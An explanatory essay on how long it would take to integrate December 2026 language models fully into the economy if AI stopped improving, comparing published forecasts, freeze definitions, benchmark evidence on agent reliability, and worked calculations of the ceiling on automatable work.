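# How long would it take to integrate today's language models fully into the economy if AI stopped improving?

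## The question and the answers people have given

Suppose no company ever released a better AI model than the ones on sale in December 2026, but people could keep using those indefinitely. Firms would keep finding uses for them, and would rewrite procedures, retrain staff and start some businesses that weren't viable before. Eventually firms would have made nearly all the profitable changes, and the effect of AI on the economy would level off. How long would it take to reach that point?

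A *capability freeze* is the supposition that AI models get no more capable than they are now while their use continues to spread. *Full integration* is the point at which the economy has made nearly all the changes that would be profitable with those models. The question is useful even to people who expect AI to keep improving, because it separates the change that existing technology will bring anyway from the change that depends on future work by AI laboratories. Published answers range from five years to several decades. Most take up a sentence or two in an interview, post or column, and few include a calculation, so it matters exactly what each person claimed.

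### What the models can do, and how technologies spread

A language model is a computer program that writes text, and often software, in response to a request. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing and then on particular tasks, rewarding good results. An *agent* is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser, a company's files or a program that runs code, to work through a task in many steps and correct its mistakes. According to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), the best models of 2022 could reliably finish tasks that take a human expert about a minute, and the length of tasks the best models can finish has doubled roughly every seven months.

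By the autumn of 2026 the tasks were far longer. Ethan Mollick, a management professor at Wharton who studies how companies adopt AI, wrote in *The Overhang* (2026) that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic could reliably do weeks of human work with proper guidance. He had one of them build a 3D reconstruction of the library in the novelist Umberto Eco's Milan apartment. The model could not find a floor plan, so it worked from a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogues. It read the spines frame by frame and found positions for roughly 5,000 identified volumes on shelves with room for 27,000, labelling each one as certain, a guess or unknown. However, Mollick chose the project and knew enough about Eco to see where the model went wrong.

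A demonstration in which nobody's savings depend on the result is better evidence of a model's capability than of its economic usefulness. *Data-centre slowdown*, a November 2026 opinion column in Mint, contrasts OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts proposing solutions to 377 open questions in mathematics with the columnist's bank, which still has no chatbot that can reliably sort out a funds transfer. The model is probably only part of the bank's difficulty, because a chatbot that moves money also needs access to accounts, permission to act and somebody who answers for its mistakes. In spring 2026 the writer Gary Rivlin called this surrounding work "wrapping" in The Wall Street Journal, and noted that each company usually has to build its own from scratch because its systems and workflows differ from those of other companies.

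Economists call technologies that demand this much adjustment *general-purpose technologies*. Most of the economy uses them, and they prompt further inventions and changes in how people work, as steam, electricity and computers did. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), lists three characteristics: wide diffusion, significant knock-on innovations, and continued improvement in the core technology. AI appears to have all three. If it stopped improving, it would lose only the third, which complicates any comparison with earlier general-purpose technologies.

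*Diffusion*, the spread of a technology through its possible users and uses, tends to follow an S-shaped curve. Few people use the technology at first, because it is unproven and awkward and the things that make it useful do not exist yet. Growth speeds up as users copy one another and suppliers supply what was missing. It slows again when the remaining users are those who have the least to gain or face the most obstacles, and this last stretch can take as long as everything before it.

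The answer depends heavily on whether the curve measures adoption or intensity of use. *Adoption* means that a person or firm has started to use the technology, however lightly. *Intensity of use* is how much of the adopter's work involves the technology. Rivlin gives the example of an insurer handling a claim for a minor car accident. The usual approach is to have AI speed up the paperwork while keeping every layer of review and approval. The larger gain would come from having AI assess the damage from the customer's photographs, approve the claim and trigger payment almost at once, which means abolishing most of the old process and some people's authority over it. An insurer that only sped up the paperwork would count as an adopter in any survey but would still have most of its integration to do.

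### The capability overhang

In 2026 *capability overhang* became a common name for the gap between what existing models can do and what people use them for, but the term has had more than one meaning. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (18 January 2026) defined it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture from them at scale. Three days later George Osborne, who heads the company's programme for governments, used it in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) to mean the gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. He cited evidence that a typical "power user" of ChatGPT uses about seven times as much of the models' advanced reasoning as a typical user, and that some countries use three times as much per person as others.

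The second meaning would give a misleading end point. Osborne's gap would close if every user caught up with today's power users, but the power users may be well short of what the models allow. Mollick's account suggests that they are. He works with these systems constantly, yet he did not know that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could operate Blender, a sophisticated 3D modelling program, until it did so while making a trailer for his book. Some of the overhang therefore consists of uses that nobody has thought to try. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in people using its product more, and its usage figures measure computing effort, which is at best a rough guide to value.

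### The answers on record

In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton at the end of 2025, Mollick said that AI development could stop that day and we would still "have 10 years of disruption as we figure stuff out". In a March 2026 post on X, quoted in gentic.news' *The AI Plateau* (2026), he estimated that existing models, even with their limitations, would take 5–10 years to transform "a substantial portion of white collar work, often unrecognizably". *The Overhang* gives no date, but says that the models of September 2026 were already enough to transform large sections of the economy and that people were barely using them.

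These statements are hard to compare because they describe different things. "Ten years of disruption" describes how long an upheaval lasts, while "a substantial portion of white-collar work" describes an amount of change, which could happen well before the upheaval ends. The statements also concern different models, since a freeze at the end of 2025 would leave weaker systems than a freeze a year later. It is not obvious whether stronger models would make full integration take more or less time. They give firms more to integrate, but they may also take less effort to fit into a business.

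*Revisiting the AGI Timeline*, an April 2026 column in Observer, also supposes that AI development stops completely, with no new models or capabilities. It estimates that the effects of AI already in use would take more than a decade to work fully through institutions, labour markets and organisational structures, but does not explain how it reached that figure.

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen compares AI to Star Trek technology that has fallen into our backyard, and asks how long we would need to integrate it with the other things humans do. He uses the comparison to criticise standard growth models, which treat a new technology as more labour, more capital or a rise in productivity. Cowen thinks AI is partly each of these, and that the models can't be relied on to predict the timing. He gives no estimate for integration, but says that electricity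 arguably took up to forty years and that he expects AI to spread faster.

Cowen's forecast assumed that AI would keep improving, but most of his reasons would still apply if it stopped, because they concern limits outside the AI. Slow-moving sectors such as government and heavily subsidised services make up a large share of the economy. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the speed of regulatory approval would become the limit. When humans and AI work together and the weakest contributor determines the quality of the result, the humans soon hold it back. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual economic growth. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) shows him still using that figure in a keynote publicised in June 2026.

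The backyard image leaves out the companies that make language models, which have strong reasons to help customers use them. Anthropic, for instance, has launched a joint venture called Ode, which the *Mint* column describes as placing the company's engineers inside businesses outside the technology industry. Such help should shorten the search for uses, but it will do less to speed up drug regulators' decisions.

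James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gave Rivlin an estimate close to Mollick's: "more like five to 10 years—not the next two or three". Landay was estimating how long it would take to transform organisations, and he did not assume that AI would stop improving, so his figure may include the effect of better models. In the same article, Rivlin concludes that AI will take about as long to reshape the economy as the internet did, which he puts at 10 to 15 years.

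Others expect integration to take decades. Michael Chui of the consulting firm McKinsey called corporate adoption a multidecade effort in the August 2025 Hindustan Times article *AI’s Big Leaps Are Slowing. That Could Be a Good Thing*. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, expects AI to take decades to have a big economic impact. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect it to take decades, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. At the short end, the Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken has argued that white-collar tasks could be automated within five years even if progress stalled. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputes this.

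| Who | Date | Freeze supposed? | Endpoint | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen, in Cowen | February 2025 | No, though the analogy resembles one | AI integrated with other human activity | No figure; faster than electricity's forty years |
| Chui, in Hindustan Times | August 2025 | No | Corporate adoption | Several decades |
| Mollick, in Knowledge at Wharton | End of 2025 | Yes | End of the disruption | 10 years |
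| Mollick, in gentic.news | March 2026 | Yes | Much white-collar work transformed | 5–10 years |
| Landay, in The Wall Street Journal | Spring 2026 | No | Organisations transformed | 5–10 years |
| Column in Observer | April 2026 | Yes | Effects fully worked through institutions and labour markets | Over 10 years |

Several of these answers could be true together, because they may refer to different degrees of integration. In an invented case where integration follows a symmetrical S-curve, the economy makes a tenth of the worthwhile changes by year 3, half by year 9 and nine-tenths by year 15. Between years 5 and 10 the share rises from about a fifth to about three-fifths, which would fit Mollick's "substantial portion". The *Observer* column's "more than a decade" would fit too. The share would not reach 99 percent until year 21 or 22, which would fit Chui's "multidecade".

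Different endpoints do not explain all of the disagreement. Hanson estimates decades for a *big* impact, which is a looser standard than completion, so his estimate is hard to reconcile with Mollick's view. People also disagree about the *ceiling*, the share of work that the frozen models could do or assist well enough, and cheaply enough, to be worth using. Daron Acemoglu, the Nobel laureate economist, told Rivlin that he expects current tools to affect only a fraction of jobs. A low ceiling can lead to an early date because less of the economy would have to change, so a short estimate is not necessarily optimistic.

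### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until September 2026, people mostly imagined a freeze to make a point about adoption. On September 12, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping dismissed the call as Cold War tactics. But Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), his November proposal for legislation,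 he called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable.

Even so, people began to ask what businesses would lose, and a common answer was that they would lose little. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, said in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most corporate customers do not use the most advanced models anyway. An October column in The National argued that a slowdown would give companies time to catch up, and that even a dramatic pause would leave them an enormous backlog of valuable uses. It cited surveys in which 88 percent of organisations used AI somewhere in 2025, although generative AI accounted for only 5.7 percent of working hours that August. The 2025 article quoting Chui had suggested that a slowdown might even help, because firms may invest more confidently when the technology stops changing.

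The argument is persuasive for a typical firm and a short delay. If the backlog would take five or ten years to clear, a year without better models would make little difference to such a firm. The argument is weaker for the heaviest users. PYMNTS cites an index from the payments company Ramp in which the top 1 percent of businesses provide the vast majority of the model companies' corporate revenue, and those businesses might notice a pause quickly. The argument also does not extend to a permanent freeze, because every firm would eventually reach the end of its backlog.

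Observers disagree about whether adoption is currently too slow or too fast. Lichtenberg (2026) argues in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* that it is too slow. IT Brew's *The industry wants AI to slow down* cites a survey in which six in ten American companies said AI was spreading faster than they could govern it. Both can be right about the same company if its staff use chatbots without rules and it has redesigned none of its processes. Emilie Schario, an engineering executive at the software company Anaconda, told IT Brew that a slowdown would let firms that are behind catch up, but that she could not say what it would involve, perhaps an end to new models or more regulation. The thought experiment is also unclear about what would stop. A ban on new models would still let developers cut prices and build better tools around the old ones, so the time to full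 integration depends on whether a freeze stops those improvements too.

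## Deciding what is frozen and what counts as finished

People who say "if progress stopped" rarely specify what would stop, though the date of full integration could vary a lot depending on the answer. "Integrated" is just as vague, since it could mean that most people have tried AI or that AI has changed how most work gets done.

### Three versions of the freeze

Under a *strict freeze*, nobody trains or adapts a model or builds new software to run one. Firms can still write better instructions, give a model more documents, retrain staff and redesign jobs around existing products.

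In a *model freeze*, the underlying models stay as they are, but firms may adapt them. They can *fine-tune* a model by training a copy of it a little further on their own examples. They can also improve the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools and files, carries out its actions and stores notes between sessions.

Under a *frontier freeze*, no developer releases a general model that outperforms the best one available in December 2026. Developers may train new models that match it at lower cost, and firms may fine-tune models and build tools.

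| | Strict freeze | Model freeze | Frontier freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions, training and procedures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, new tools and harnesses | No | Yes | Yes |
| New, cheaper models that match today's best | No | No | Yes |
| New general models that beat today's best | No | No | No |

The strict freeze is hard to imagine in practice because today's agents write software. An insurer that asked an agent to connect its claims and payment systems would already be building a new tool. The strict freeze is mainly useful for showing how much of an estimate depends on further engineering. The frontier freeze is the best default for estimating integration time. It halts what people usually mean by AI progress, and developers would have no reason to stop cutting costs just because models stopped becoming more capable.

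### What tools and adaptation add to a fixed model

Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed early evidence on this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), including techniques such as giving a model a web browser or having it choose the best of several answers. They estimated that for most techniques, developers would have needed more than five times as much computing power in training to get the same improvement, and for some more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. However, developers have since built many of these techniques into their models, so firms could not get the same gains again after a freeze in 2026.

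The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has a more recent comparison. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks covering 89 roles, and each task has five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an engineer starts by working out the cost of upgrading an old chip design and ends by writing a notice of known faults for customers. The team ran the same six models in two harnesses. When the models could revise their work once after feedback, they completed an average of 28.2 percent of assignments in a harness called Hermes-Agent and 16.8 percent in one called OpenClaw. The better software got about two-thirds more finished work out of the same models. Both harnesses already exist, so a firm could make this switch even under a strict freeze.

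Feedback and a second attempt also helped, by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own harness, still completed only 47.7 percent of assignments. This measure is harsh because an assignment fails if the work misses anything on a checklist that averages 27 items, and a failure also forfeits the assignments after it. The test also left out newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

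Fine-tuning is easier to justify for large organisations than for small ones. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 makes full use of its hardware only when it is producing more than about 2,400 pieces of text at once. A big company with its own version might generate that much traffic, but a single user with a private version might pay a hundred times more for the computing behind each answer. This extra cost applies when a firm changes the whole model, and is much less of a problem if the firm's knowledge fits in a small add-on to a model that many customers share.

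These measurements do not show how far adaptation could go after five or ten years of work on the same models. Developers have replaced each leading model within months, so firms have had little reason to find out.

### How quickly the same capability gets cheaper

AI companies usually charge by the *token*, a word or part of a word. Stanford's AI Index Report 2025 estimated that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. However, the cheaper model was new and much smaller, and a freeze would rule out new models. Cheaper chips, more efficient ways of running existing models and thinner profit margins would still bring prices down, but probably more slowly.

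Under a frontier freeze, existing capabilities could keep getting cheaper. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his weekly AI newsletter (*AI #188*) that OpenAI was pitching GPT-6.1 Sol as close in quality to its much more expensive Astra model, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. A few days later, Anthropic priced the small Claude Haiku 5.5 at a twentieth of that, according to *AI #189*. These are list prices at one moment, and the claim about Sol's quality is OpenAI's. They show that developers were still working on cheaper versions of recent capabilities in autumn 2026, but not how fast prices were falling.

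Firms could also save a lot of money by choosing better among existing models. In the *Continual Learning Exam*, Hy3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each completed 27.3 percent of assignments in the same harness, but the full run cost $16 with Hy3 and $97 with DeepSeek.

Falling prices increase the amount of integration worth doing, as well as speeding up adoption. Suppose AI does a job that used to take $50 of labour, and its cost falls from $5 to 50 cents. The saving rises by only a tenth, from $45 to $49.50. The larger effect would be that jobs worth a dollar or two, which nobody would have given to the $5 system, become worth giving to AI. Under a frontier freeze, the amount of worthwhile integration would therefore grow for a while after the freeze began.

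### Bricken and Patel's disagreement

Trenton Bricken made his five-year claim in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025), a conversation with Patel and Bricken's Anthropic colleague Sholto Douglas. Bricken said that even if AI progress totally stalled, we should expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years, because they are so valuable and data on them is so easy to collect. He thought this would hold "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed that existing algorithms were sufficient given enough of the right data, and said the cost would be trivial next to the salaries paid for the work.

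In this scenario, researchers stop discovering better algorithms, but AI companies could go on recording how people do their jobs, turning the recordings into exercises and training models on them. A general model that learned bookkeeping this way in 2029 would be better at bookkeeping than today's models, so a frontier freeze would forbid that model. Firms could do some of this training themselves by fine-tuning under a model freeze or a frontier freeze, but nobody could do any of it under a strict freeze. So Bricken's five years can't be used as an estimate for any of the three freezes without an argument that firms' own fine-tuning would be enough.

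Patel replied in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that he thought less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would go away if progress stopped that day. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to make language models useful in producing his podcast, for tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking clips to post, and rated them five out of ten. He thought they fell short because they lack *continual learning*, the ability to keep improving at a job through experience. A model could pick up his preferences while they drafted an essay together, but it lost them when the session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle.

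Bricken allowed more training during the stall, but that doesn't fully explain why he and Patel disagree. Patel wrote that white-collar work would be in a substantially similar position "even if we get more data". He allows for much of what Bricken relies on and still expects a different result.

Part of the remaining gap arises because Bricken was talking about tasks and Patel about employment. If AI took over 60 percent of everyone's tasks in a ten-person accounts department, the firm might cut six posts, or it might keep all ten people and have them chase late payments that nobody had time for before. Bricken could be right about tasks in either case, and Patel would be right about jobs in the second. Patel also gave no deadline, so his 25 percent may describe the eventual outcome rather than the situation after five years.

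They do disagree about whether it would be worthwhile to teach models the small, local parts of a job. Patel's best example, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), is a biologist who told him that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answered that a lab would need one training process for the way it prepares its slides and another for each further small task, while a human would just learn them.

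This is a question about fixed costs. Training a model for a task is worthwhile if

number of uses × saving per use > cost of data, training and checking.

If the set-up costs $20,000 and each use saves $2, the task has to come up more than 10,000 times to save money overall. Standard bookkeeping happens far more often than that because millions of people do it in similar ways, but work on one laboratory's slides may not. Bricken's argument is therefore strongest for work that is similar everywhere, and Patel's for work that depends on a particular employer.

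Mowshowitz's reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, questions whether the set-up has to be so laborious. A few paragraphs of Patel's writing were enough to teach a model his style within a session, so Mowshowitz suggests starting each session with a collection of good examples. He also points out that employers spend years training people, and that almost nobody has put comparable effort into training an AI for one position. A stall would make that effort more attractive. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose comments Mowshowitz quotes, thought that fine-tuning would probably solve the podcast problems, and that an AI could run the training itself. But he shared Patel's doubt that white-collar work would be massively automated without further progress.

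### Whether newer models weaken Patel's premise

The models have changed a lot since June 2025, when Greenblatt wrote that AI could not match a human software engineer given three hours, mostly because it was a poor agent or got confused. By September 2026, Mollick was reporting that AI had done weeks of human work in one guided project. It matters less that models forget everything at the end of a session when a session can contain a whole project.

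Patel considers a stronger version of this point in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026. He doubts that a model could become productive simply by keeping six months of work in its *context*, the text it can take into account at once. Six months is how long people say new employees take to become productive. Storing more and more text becomes unmanageable, he argues, and people learn by compressing experience into something more general. In the August essay he still maintains that an AI that can only write notes for its next session can't do whole jobs as competently as a human.

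Experiments on fixed models suggest that such notes and records help, but that a lot of the possible benefit is still missing. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave AI systems sequences of related problems. One consisted of 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats, so that a system that worked out the conventions early could answer later questions with fewer searches. The researchers compared each system's score when it remembered earlier problems with its score when it started afresh every time, and defined

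gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without).

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record of its earlier work in its context, had a gain of about 25 percent. If it scored 40 out of 100 without memory, for instance, it would score about 55 with it. The same model keeping a notepad gained 18 percent. A more elaborate memory system called ACE gained 9 percent and cost the most of any system tested. A common failure was sticking with wrong early guesses after feedback had contradicted them.

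*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern with newer agents, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. The agents had 30 minutes for each of a series of machine-learning problems. A quarter of the way through, agents that remembered earlier problems led those starting afresh by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Experience made the agents faster without reliably making their final work better. Speed is worth money to an employer, but half-hour problems can't show whether an agent would keep improving over six months in a job.

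In a sponsor's message published with *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel describes an agent at his workplace that matches his notes on a rough cut of an interview to the exact moments they refer to. A human editor still makes the cuts. The example comes from an advertisement, but this division of labour is consistent with his argument.

Patel's claim that users are stuck with the abilities a model has "out of the box" is therefore too strong if the freeze comes in December 2026 and firms can still build tools. His narrower claim, that models do not learn a job over months as a good employee does, has held up so far. The 25 percent figure should not carry over to this freeze, because it was for a freeze at the models of June 2025, and today's models can do much more before their inability to learn on the job limits them.

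In the December essay he calls slow diffusion a "cope", an excuse for what the models can't do, and notes that firms absorb new employees all the time. If he is right, the frozen models would have limited uses, so the economy might finish integrating them fairly soon.

### Where to put the finish line

There are at least five points at which an estimate could stop the clock, and they would usually come in this order:

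1. Most workers have tried AI. One question to a chatbot is enough.
2. Most firms use it, perhaps in a single department.
3. Most *feasible* working hours involve it, meaning the hours people spend on work below the ceiling.
4. Firms have reorganised work around it, as Rivlin's insurer would by replacing its old claims process.
5. Ninety percent of the long-run productivity gain has arrived.

The share of organisations that have adopted AI can be much higher than the share of feasible use they have reached. Most organisations had adopted AI by August 2025, when 5.7 percent of working hours involved generative AI. If the ceiling were 40 percent of working hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, those hours would be about 14 percent of the feasible total.

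The number of working hours that involve AI is a useful measure early on, but it can mislead later. When an insurer's staff use AI to process claims, their hours count. If the insurer then automates simple claims completely, the hours spent on them disappear from the survey, and measured use may fall even as integration deepens. How much firms reorganise is closer to what matters, but it is hard to measure because a firm can announce a transformation without changing much.

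Measuring productivity avoids both problems. The long-run gain is how much more the economy could produce per unit of labour and capital after fully adjusting to the frozen models than it could without them. Integration is complete when 90 percent of that gain has arrived. But nobody can observe the long-run gain in advance, so an estimate has to start with an assumption about its size. Under a frontier freeze, the estimate also has to allow for the extra work that becomes worthwhile as prices fall.

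The target can't be 100 percent, because an S-curve approaches its ceiling without ever reaching it. The most common S-curve, the logistic, has the formula

share completed at time *t* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))),

where *m* is the year in which the share reaches half and *k* sets the speed. For any finite *t* the share is below 1. In the earlier invented case, where *m* is 9 and the share reaches 90 percent by year 15, it does not reach 99.9 percent until around year 28 or 99.99 percent until around year 34. That last step adds more than six years and less than 0.1 percent of the total gain. Real data could not distinguish such small differences from ordinary changes in productivity anyway.

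Ninety percent is a convention, and nearby figures would also be reasonable. In the same example, an 80 percent target would be reached in about year 13 and a 95 percent target in year 17.

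## Estimating how much work current models could do

To estimate from adoption data when integration would finish, we also need a ceiling, meaning the share of all work in which the frozen models could usefully take part. Suppose surveys showed that firms had fitted AI into 6 percent of all work. Suppose also that integration followed the invented curve from earlier, taking six years to go from a tenth of the ceiling to half and six more to reach nine-tenths. If the ceiling were 12 percent of work, firms would already be at half and would reach nine-tenths in six years. If it were 60 percent, they would be at a tenth and would need twelve years.

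To estimate the ceiling, start with the tasks a model could technically help with, remove those it can't do reliably enough, and then remove those where using it costs more than it saves. Added up over every task in the economy,

ceiling = Σ (wage share × feasible share × worthwhile share).

The *wage share* is the fraction of all pay that people earn by doing the task. Weighting by wages keeps a task that a few hundred people do from counting as much as one that millions do. The *feasible share*, which covers the first two steps, is the fraction of the task on which a model's output is good enough to use, either as it stands or as help to a person. The *worthwhile share* is the fraction of that feasible work where using the model saves more than it costs.

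Take an insurance claims clerk, with figures invented to show the arithmetic:

| Task | Wage share | Feasible share | Worthwhile share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking forms and entering data | 35% | 80% | 90% | 25.2% |
| Writing to customers and repairers | 25% | 70% | 80% | 14.0% |
| Calculating routine payments | 20% | 50% | 60% | 6.0% |
| Handling disputes | 20% | 20% | 25% | 1.0% |
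| Whole job | 100% | | | 46.2% |

A model could help with about 60 percent of this clerk's work, but it would be worth using for only 46 percent of the clerk's total work. If claims clerks earned 0.2 percent of all wages, they would add about 0.09 percentage points to the economy-wide ceiling. A full estimate would repeat this calculation for hundreds of occupations. Nobody has measured the feasible and worthwhile shares for all of them, so the evidence has to come from studies that each cover one step.

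### Tasks a model could help with

Economists call a task *exposed* to AI if AI could speed it up by some set amount. Eloundou and colleagues made the best-known estimate for language models in 2023, counting a task as exposed if a model of GPT-4's ability could at least double a worker's productivity at it. They estimated that about 80 percent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 percent could have at least half affected (quoted in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*).

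Those two numbers give only a loose estimate of the most work current models could do. If 19 percent of workers have at least half their tasks exposed and another 61 percent have between a tenth and a half, the exposed share of all tasks could be anywhere from 16 to 52 percent.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, used a lower threshold, counting any task where a language model could save at least 10 percent of the time. They had GPT-4 assess tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation, and it judged that 11,768 of 18,786, or 62.6 percent, met the threshold. A task where AI saves six minutes an hour therefore counts as much as one it can do alone.

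A third estimate comes from Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School and the research arm of the consulting firm Accenture, who used an AI model to analyse the tasks in all job categories. They found that AI could automate or augment 41 percent of all work tasks today, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet*. Fuller also said that only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed, possibly because of faulty data or staff who don't know the tools. Training and better data could fix much of that, so the low success rate is more relevant to how quickly firms could integrate current models than to how much work the models could eventually do.

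None of these figures shows that a model would do the exposed tasks well. In the first two studies, people or GPT-4 judged from a description of a task whether AI could help with it.

### Tasks it does reliably enough

Small error rates compound over a long job. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it will complete a job with ten steps that must all be right about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10), and one with twenty steps 36 percent of the time. To complete the ten-step job 95 percent of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.5 percent of the time. All this assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never fixes any. If it noticed and fixed half of its mistakes, it would complete the ten-step job 78 percent of the time.

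If most work consisted of chains like this, success would fall steeply as tasks got longer, and each better model would suddenly make a new range of long tasks possible. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern "crashing waves" and contrast it with "rising tides", where models improve gradually on short and long tasks alike.

To see which was closer to the truth, they collected over 60,000 ratings of answers that 41 models gave to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. The raters had all worked in the relevant occupation, and nobody told them that AI had written the answers. The raters judged that a manager would accept 60 percent of the answers without edits. About 50 percent were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent were better. The success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower for tasks that took a person ten times as long.

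If AI stopped improving, this rising-tide pattern would mean that the models' failures were spread across short and long tasks, so a firm could not hand over every task below a certain length. It would have to find out task by task what the models can do.

The newest models in the study date from August 2025. By then the best ones produced acceptable answers to more than 70 percent of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, up from about 60 percent in spring 2024. Extending that trend to December 2026 gives a little under 80 percent. However, the test left out some of the difficulty of real work. Each request contained all the information the models needed, so they didn't have to find the right file or ask a colleague what the client meant, and they only had to write replies of up to 700 words.

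The Remote Labor Index is a much harder test. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. To pass, the AI has to deliver finished work that human judges consider at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did this on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent when the test came out less than a year earlier.

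Many of these projects involve visual design, which is a small part of what most office workers do, so 15.8 percent would be too low an estimate for office work. It is also too low an estimate for models frozen today, because Fable 5 already has a successor. But success on the index did not fall as projects got longer, which supports Mertens and colleagues on that point. Current models fail at some things a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finish some coding tasks in minutes that would take a person hours.

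In software, task length matters more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's *time horizon*. The 50 percent horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that METR predicts the agent will complete half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but that none was good enough at work that depends on judgment.

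Agents do worse in AI companies' own records than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour ones. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and broken tools. He thinks agents do better on benchmarks because a computer has to be able to grade the answers, which favours tidy tasks.

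Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tested the strongest public models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of those models, nor any of four others, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. A model can fall short of that standard and still be a useful assistant. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests, including GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI and human work in 44 occupations. It concluded that the tasks are so self-contained that even high scores wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole profession.

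These results range from 16 percent to nearly 80 percent mainly because they cover different kinds of work and use different standards of success, so no single figure applies to all work. For work that comes with clear instructions and ends in a short document, 70 or 80 percent is a reasonable estimate of what models could do. For projects that need several programs and a professional finish, the share may be 20 percent or less if nobody corrects the result.

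### How reliable is reliable enough

A model that fails most of the time can still be worth using if failures are cheap to spot. If a person checks each attempt and redoes the failed ones from scratch, AI saves money when

chance of success × cost of doing the task by hand > cost of running the model + cost of checking.

If a model has a 35 percent chance of completing a six-hour research task, the expected saving is 2.1 hours of a researcher's pay. The attempt is worthwhile if running the model and checking its work cost less than that.

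The Remote Labor Index gives a less favourable result. Its projects are worth about $580 each on average. If Fable 5's successes were spread evenly across cheap and expensive projects, a client could spend about $92 per attempt, including the cost of checking the work, before losing money. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project for computing alone. It did not always use the full budget, but a client who gave it every project could easily lose money. Clients would do much better if they had learned which projects it was good at and gave it only those.

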